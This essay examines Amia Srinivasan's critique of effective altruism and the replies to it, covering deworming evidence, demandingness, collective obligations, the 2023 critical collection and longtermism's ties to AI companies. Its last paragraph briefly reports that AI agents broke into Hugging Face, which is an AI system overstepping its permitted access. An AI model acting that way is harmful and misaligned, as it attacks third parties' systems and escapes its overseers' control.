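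In the other letter, Yannis Gourtsoyannis, a doctor, said the book's claim about deworming was wrong. The claim depended almost entirely on a 2004 study by Miguel and Kremer, which he said a new analysis by Aiken, Davey and colleagues had "debunked". MacAskill replied that the coding errors found in the new analysis affected a different result, the benefit to untreated pupils at schools between 3 and 6 kilometres away. He said that the effect on attendance remained, and that in any case he relied mainly on the evidence about later earnings.

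"Debunked" was too strong, but MacAskill's defence had moved away from his book's claim of significant gains in school performance and attendance. He later acknowledged that the 20 per cent rise in earnings he had reported applied only to former pupils in paid employment. The benefits are hard to measure partly because few of the children are badly infected. SoGive's *Economic losers* puts the share with moderate or heavy infections at about 1.3 per cent in the populations that GiveWell's recommended programmes treat.

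Gourtsoyannis also made the political argument that a decent, well-resourced school system is what improves education. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports reprinted his letter and, when defenders of effective altruism objected to the word "debunked", replied that nothing they had sent refuted this larger claim. That is true, but it doesn't help someone with a small sum to give away. A deworming pill costs about 50 cents, while a national school system is beyond any individual donor's means. Gourtsoyannis and MacAskill were answering different questions, as were Srinivasan and McMahan.

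### The most good, or some good

Srinivasan opens her moral case with a dilemma about how much effective altruism demands. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if you must ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you must also give up luxuries to save children far away. MacAskill is sympathetic to this argument but says that a "cushy lifestyle" is acceptable if you donate a lot. Srinivasan replies that effective altruism either demands that people do the most good possible, which would overhaul most people's lives, or asks them only to make things better, which every decent person already accepts.

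Todd answers that people should do the most good they can with a significant share of their resources, which in practice means more than 10 per cent. Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, similarly holds that the aim is to get the best return on whatever moral effort you invest. This escapes the dilemma because it restricts where people give without requiring them to give everything. Plenty of decent people give to a local soup kitchen without asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and under Todd's principle they should ask.

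Some people in the movement may have understood it differently. Like Srinivasan, one commenter on Todd's thread had associated effective altruism with the more radical demand. Simpson reads MacAskill's book as saying that we should try to live as morally good a life as possible.

Defenders of the principle also need a reason to stop at 10 per cent, or at any other figure. The natural one is that you have your own life, with people and projects that matter especially to you. But if personal ties can justify keeping 90 per cent of your income, a critic will ask why they can't also influence how you give the other 10. Todd could reply that this part is for helping others, and that no stranger has a special claim on you. Srinivasan's next examples test that reply.

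### The friend and the hospital

Suppose you could spend a few hours either consoling a bereaved friend or earning money to give to an effective charity. Srinivasan says that, on a utilitarian calculation, you should earn the money. The direct calculation supports her, though Todd doubted it. If you would earn $150 in those hours, then on the figures in Srinivasan's review, $3,400 per life saved and 36.5 QALYs per life, the donation buys about 1.6 years of healthy life, a large benefit compared with one evening's comfort. To justify staying with the friend, a utilitarian would have to include indirect effects, such as what becomes of people who routinely abandon their friends.

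Todd also pointed out that effective altruists don't aim to give all their time to helping others, so they can stay with the friend even if utilitarians can't. Srinivasan thinks this still gets the situation wrong. In her view, you should stay because your friend is in distress, whether or not you have done enough good elsewhere.

The thought comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her partly because he has concluded that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many". Williams's wider objection, as McMahan explains it, was that utilitarianism alienates people from what matters most to them. It gives your own projects and attachments no more weight than anyone else's, and Williams thought that accepting this would mean giving up what makes life worth living.

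Srinivasan extends the argument to MacAskill's decision not to donate to the Fistula Foundation. He had visited a hospital it supported in Addis Ababa and hugged women suffering from fistula, a severe childbirth injury. He thought he could help people more elsewhere, and that it was arbitrary which hospital he had happened to visit. Srinivasan answers that we also meet our friends by chance, and that chance takes on a different meaning once it is part of a life. She suggests that even a brief hug or a word of thanks might be enough to change its meaning. *Errata for Doing Good Better* adds that MacAskill made the choice in 2009 because of the cost of each operation.

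The friend is a much better example than the hospital. Friends have a history together and rely on each other, so a friend you leave alone in her grief has a complaint against you that a stranger wouldn't have. A single visit creates a much weaker tie. It could give MacAskill a good reason to donate to the women he met, but it hardly makes it wrong to help other women who are in equal need and can be helped more cheaply. Srinivasan asks whether it is just as unfair that these women have a condition too expensive to be worth funding. It is unfair, but choosing them would leave more people without help.

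### Killing and failing to save

In one of his two answers to the argument from Williams, McMahan denies that effective altruism depends on utilitarianism, since Singer and the philosopher Peter Unger based their arguments for giving on moral beliefs that most people already hold. Alice Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) rejects his claim that such arguments are free of theoretical commitments. McMahan is right that refuting utilitarianism wouldn't refute Singer's example of the drowning child. But that example only supports a duty to give, and you need further premises to show that people must give wherever the total benefit is greatest.

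McMahan also challenges the idea that having my own life and projects excuses me from saving a stranger. If it does, he says, the same facts should excuse me from the duty not to kill her when killing her matters as much to my projects as avoiding the rescue does. Nobody accepts that, so he concludes that something is wrong with the excuse.

The usual reply is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. You may refuse to give a stranger a kidney she needs, but you may not take one of hers, even if your need is just as great. If the duty not to kill is much stronger than the duty to save, the same personal cost can outweigh the duty to save without outweighing the duty not to kill. McMahan's argument holds the cost to the agent constant but doesn't show that the two duties are equally strong, so as it stands, the distinction between harming and failing to help blocks the argument.

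Srinivasan also has better grounds for using the distinction than he allows. He treats the personal point of view only as a source of excuses, but she also uses it to explain obligations. She thinks you ought to stay with your friend, and ought not to deal in subprime mortgages even if the profits would do more good than harm, because what you do with your life matters as well as what happens as a result. Anyone who believes that has a reason to treat killing differently from letting die.

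But this doesn't tell us how much we may keep for ourselves. The man who lets the child drown to protect his clothes hasn't harmed anyone either, yet almost everybody thinks he acts terribly. The distinction is also less comfortable for Srinivasan because she blames global misery partly on trade, debt and the exploitation of labour. If people in rich countries profit from these, then some of what they call failing to help is really harm, and they may owe the poor much more than 10 per cent.

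## How later critics and defenders took up the essay

The philosophers who took up Srinivasan's essay were more interested in its politics than in AI, the subject of its title. She had conceded that effective altruism's principles allow people to work for systemic change, even revolution. This left it unclear whether she objected to the principles or only to how effective altruists apply them.

Brian Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the institutional critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If the evidence suggests that reform would do the most good, effective altruists should work for reform, and Berkey allows that perhaps all of them should spend most of their time on it. A critic who insists that people should work for reform even when it has almost no chance of succeeding has to deny,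 implausibly, that our reasons for joining an effort weaken as its prospects worsen.

Berkey also suspects that many of these critics think funding work on existential risk is misguided. Yet some reforms also offer a small chance of an enormous benefit, and he sees no clear principle for preferring them both to bed nets and to preventing extinction. This objection applies to Srinivasan, since she ridicules concern about AI risk but complains that revolution doesn't get a fair hearing. She could reply that revolutions have happened, whereas in 2015 nobody had seen an AI catastrophe. That would help her defend the probability of a revolution, but not the value of the society that would follow it.

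Berkey also makes a weaker argument, that respect for today's poor can't require moving money from aid to global reform, because reform takes so long that it would mostly help different people in the future. This may be true of a new world order, but cancelling a country's debts could help people within a few years. Longtermists can't use the argument, because they also pass over some of today's poor for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

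### Two groups and a better plan

In 2019, Alexander Dietz tried to make the critique more precise. He argued that effective altruism neglects collective obligations, the duties people have as a group. In his hypothetical example, two groups of donors must each fund either aid or a political reform. Aid from one group does 6 units of good, while the reform achieves nothing unless both groups fund it.

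| | Group 2 funds aid | Group 2 funds reform |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 funds aid** | 12 | 6 |
| **Group 1 funds reform** | 6 | 20 |

If Group 1 expects Group 2 to fund aid, it should fund aid as well, because that yields 12 units rather than 6. Group 2 reasons in the same way. Each then does the most good it can, given what the other does, but together they achieve 8 units less than if both had funded reform. Had both funded reform, neither would have had a reason to switch. So following the instruction to do the most good you can doesn't guarantee the better outcome.

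Donald Regan used this kind of case against utilitarianism in 1980. Applied to effective altruism, it partly spells out Srinivasan's complaint that the movement is too individualistic.

The obvious answer is that the groups should talk to each other. Let p be the probability that Group 2 funds reform. For Group 1, the expected values are:

Reform: 20p + 6(1 − p)

Aid: 6p + 12(1 − p)

Reform is better when p is above 0.3, so Group 1 needs only a fair amount of confidence, not a promise. Suppose a meeting would mean giving up 1 unit of good. It is worth holding if it has more than a one in eight chance of moving both groups from aid to reform. Broi argues more generally in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that contacting other people is itself something an individual can do, so even a strict individualist can see its value. He adds that effective altruists already have conferences and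 an online forum where they can make such plans.

Broi also borrows an argument that people don't need to reason as a team. It makes sense for me to do my part in the best joint plan only if I expect you to do yours. But if I expect that, I already have reason to join in by my own calculation, and team reasoning adds nothing. This is correct once the expectation exists, but it doesn't explain where the expectation comes from. Two groups have a reason to expect reform from each other if both are known to look for the best joint plan, but if they look only at their own next move, they may need the meeting before they can expect it.

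Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, answers Dietz differently. He thinks the other critics, including Srinivasan, want to change what individuals ought to do, while Dietz mainly adds duties for groups. He also points out that individuals can have a duty to be ready to cooperate with others trying to do the most good. If so, effective altruists can explain why the groups should meet without saying that groups have their own obligations.

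These replies work well when both groups want the same thing. They are less convincing when the second group is a trade union or a political party, which may prefer a different reform and distrust the donors. Broi admits that effective altruists disagree a lot about politics even among themselves, and that each would also have to believe the others saw the situation the same way. Organising the groups is a good answer in principle, but doing so is a large part of political work.

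### Thresholds and low-hanging fruit

Broi's own version of the critique challenges the movement's working methods rather than its principles. Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, so that an extra pound adds little to a well-funded cause, just as an extra doctor adds little in Britain. They therefore favour neglected causes and talk of picking the low-hanging fruit first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, compared this to prospecting for gold, where the first people to arrive can pick nuggets off the ground. Broi replies that there may be a much bigger seam deep below, which a team that spends its time on nuggets will never reach.

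He changes the numbers in Dietz's game to match. Aid from one group does 0.6 units of good, aid from both does only 1, and reform does 2 but needs both groups. Reform is then the better choice once a group is about 22 per cent confident that the other will join it. An evaluator who considers only what one group's money can do will never notice reform as an option. One who does notice it might save money for years or pool it with other donors, but neither course follows from the rule about low-hanging fruit.

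Broi's objection comes closest to Srinivasan's point that marginal reasoning treats institutions as fixed, and it shows when that is a mistake. The mistake may be rare, however, because he accepts that people seldom know where the threshold is. Suppose a campaign will succeed once it has raised some amount between £0 and £10 million, and every amount is equally likely. Each extra million then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so the first million is worth as much as the last. Broi's objection matters when the campaigners know that the threshold lies between, say, £8 million and £10 million, because the chance of success then stays at zero until they have raised £8 million and rises to 100% over the next £2 million.

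Broi adds that making the easiest improvements first can make deeper change harder. If a charity opens a good clinic, the patients who would have pressed the government hardest for a better one may go to the charity and stop complaining. The development economists raised the same worry, which applies to some kinds of aid much more than others. Broi argues that effective altruists using the movement's tools might miss a reform that does more good than bed nets, if one exists, which they should regard as a fault by their own standards. He doesn't claim to have found such a reform.

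### The foreword of 2023

Srinivasan returned to effective altruism in her foreword to Adams, Crary and Gruen's *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays by scholars and activists. In 2015 her main political charge was neglect, and she reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* after it had persuaded her to give. In the foreword she asks whether the movement systematically hurts the people it promises to help, by eroding democratic decision-making, creating perverse incentives and strengthening the structures that cause their suffering. She also asks whether its ideas of the good and of reason are too thin, and whether it props up systems of oppression while assuring those who benefit from them that they are morally beyond reproach.

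She puts all this as questions, and she accepts that many effective altruists sincerely want to improve the world. But she now wants to judge the movement by what it does as well as by what it says about itself, and she thinks its members should learn from liberation movements instead of treating them as examples of ineffectiveness.

This avoids Berkey's argument, because a movement with sound principles can still do damage. It also gives the critics more to prove, since they must show that effective altruism has harmed people overall. That takes counterfactual reasoning, which they tend to distrust.

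The collection contains some evidence, nearly all of it about animal charities. One chapter describes campaigns for cage-free eggs in India. Middle-class shoppers there may think cage-free eggs are the humane choice, but these eggs also come from factory farms and are much more like ordinary factory eggs than like the eggs of hens that roam freely. Other contributors say that campaigns for meat substitutes do little for people in poor American neighbourhoods or outside Brazil's cities, who can't afford the products or can't find them in shops. In *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*, an essay accompanying the book, Gruen cites cryptocurrency's financial scandals as a sign of the dangers of earning to give. These objections are real, but they apply only to particular campaigns and one kind of career.

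Crary's more ambitious chapter is a version of *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, which cites Srinivasan both as a critic who draws on Bernard Williams and for the view that effective altruism demands the wrong things. Crary rejects the attempt to view morality from no particular standpoint. In her view, values are part of the social world, and only someone with the right sensibility can recognise them. The right response to a situation is sometimes to help people and sometimes to give them what they are owed. She thinks there is no neutral standpoint from which to add these up, so talk of doing "the most good" is confused.

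If Crary is right, Berkey can't simply invite the critics to include justice in the calculation. But Crary's argument doesn't fully support her conclusion. She accepts that promoting other people's well-being is one proper aim among several. When two charities share that aim and one prevents ten times as many deaths as the other, you can compare them without a theory of all value. She also says that it is confused to evaluate political movements by their causal effects. Yet activists constantly ask, with good reason, whether a boycott or a strike worked.

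Crary's example of the damage is Animal Charity Evaluators' list of recommended groups for 2019. Six of the nine mainly tried to improve conditions within industrial farming. Crary thinks such improvements might hasten the end of factory farms or help them survive. Evidence could help settle this disagreement about consequences.

### The reviews of the collection

Chappell, who had defended the movement's aims elsewhere, wrote a scathing review of the book. He complained that it lists harms without comparing them with the benefits to the people or animals the charities help, and he noted that the word "trade-off" doesn't appear in it. Many of the harms fell on activists who had lost out on grants, and he thought they would have made the same complaints even if effective altruists had been right about everything.

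He is right about the missing comparison, which is the book's main weakness as a reply to people who care about results. His point about the activists shows only that their complaints prove little by themselves. It doesn't apply to the chapter on Indian eggs, which he called the most constructive in the book.

Chappell also had to correct himself. He had quoted Matthew Halteman, one of the contributors, as saying that it was morally ill-advised to spend tens of millions on technological long shots while neglecting injustices that are hurting people now. Halteman, who had tried harder than most of the contributors to be fair to both sides, replied that he had introduced those words with "One might object that". Just before that, he had said that a reasonable person might think it too expensive to guard against a misaligned AI fifty years away, and might also think it wise to spend something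 on the danger. Chappell apologised and removed the passage.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew is a more sympathetic reader. His *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* takes up Srinivasan's remark that liberation movements are sources of "radical political imagination". To calculate an expected value, you first need a list of the ways the world might go. He thinks effective altruists tend to get theirs from science fiction and a few prominent people, so they may leave out whole kinds of society. They could also learn something from communes and other small experiments, although these show only roughly how a whole country would work.

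Pettigrew then uses Berkey's comparison against effective altruists. Longtermists recommend very slightly raising a tiny chance of a wonderful future, and revolutionaries do much the same. Both could make things far worse, so effective altruists can't dismiss revolution just because it is unlikely to succeed or might end badly. He thinks the present evidence allows reasonable people to take either side. The comparison works against both longtermists and revolutionaries, because anyone who accepts one of these gambles and rejects the other has to say why the odds or the stakes are different.

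Pettigrew is less impressed by the book's appeal to personal care. Adams defends Peter Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. Singer had said this was probably not the best use of his money. Pettigrew estimates that five years in a British nursing home cost about £200,000, which on effective altruists' figures could prevent the deaths of fifty children. He thinks Singer may have been entitled to spend the money but had good reason to hesitate. This case is harder than Srinivasan's example of a grieving friend, who needed only an evening of someone's time. Pettigrew adds that when rich people look after only those close to them, the money stays among the rich.

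### Longtermism and the AI companies

The editors end the collection with a coda asking what is wrong with longtermism. Chappell thought the coda was sneering in tone and didn't engage with the arguments. Anything more Srinivasan may have said about AI risk since 2015 has played no visible part in this debate, and Crary has taken the attack furthest. Crary (2026) argued in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk given in the Netherlands that April, that longtermism lets technology companies present building AI as philanthropy. She doesn't mention Srinivasan, so the talk parallels the 2015 essay but isn't evidence of its influence.

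Crary's account still closely parallels Srinivasan's. Srinivasan thought that people in technology enjoyed hearing that their work was overwhelmingly important. Crary describes the results, such as Elon Musk calling his businesses philanthropy and, in 2022, sharing a paper by Nick Bostrom as "likely the most important paper ever written".

She also disputes the usual history, in which effective altruists began with poverty and moved on to AI. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002, and Toby Ord was working with him by 2006, three years before Ord founded Giving What We Can. This complicates Benjamin Todd's claim that the movement's early members came to AI only after years of argument. But Ord's work with Bostrom doesn't mean that his concern about poverty was a cover for something else, and his charity sent its members' money to the poor.

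Crary's moral objection is that longtermists add up well-being across all of time, so a vast digital population in the future can outweigh almost any suffering now. This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the total view without limits, but it doesn't affect arguments for AI safety research that count only people alive today. She also says that those who fear a rogue AI still think building advanced AI matters more than justice or the environment. But her own example of an extreme pessimist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants governments to stop AI research, by bombing data centres if necessary, so his views would give an AI company very little moral cover.

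Finally, Crary doubts that language models will become agents, since an agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Three months after her talk, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It's debatable whether those systems were agents in her sense, but they didn't need to be to carry out the attack.
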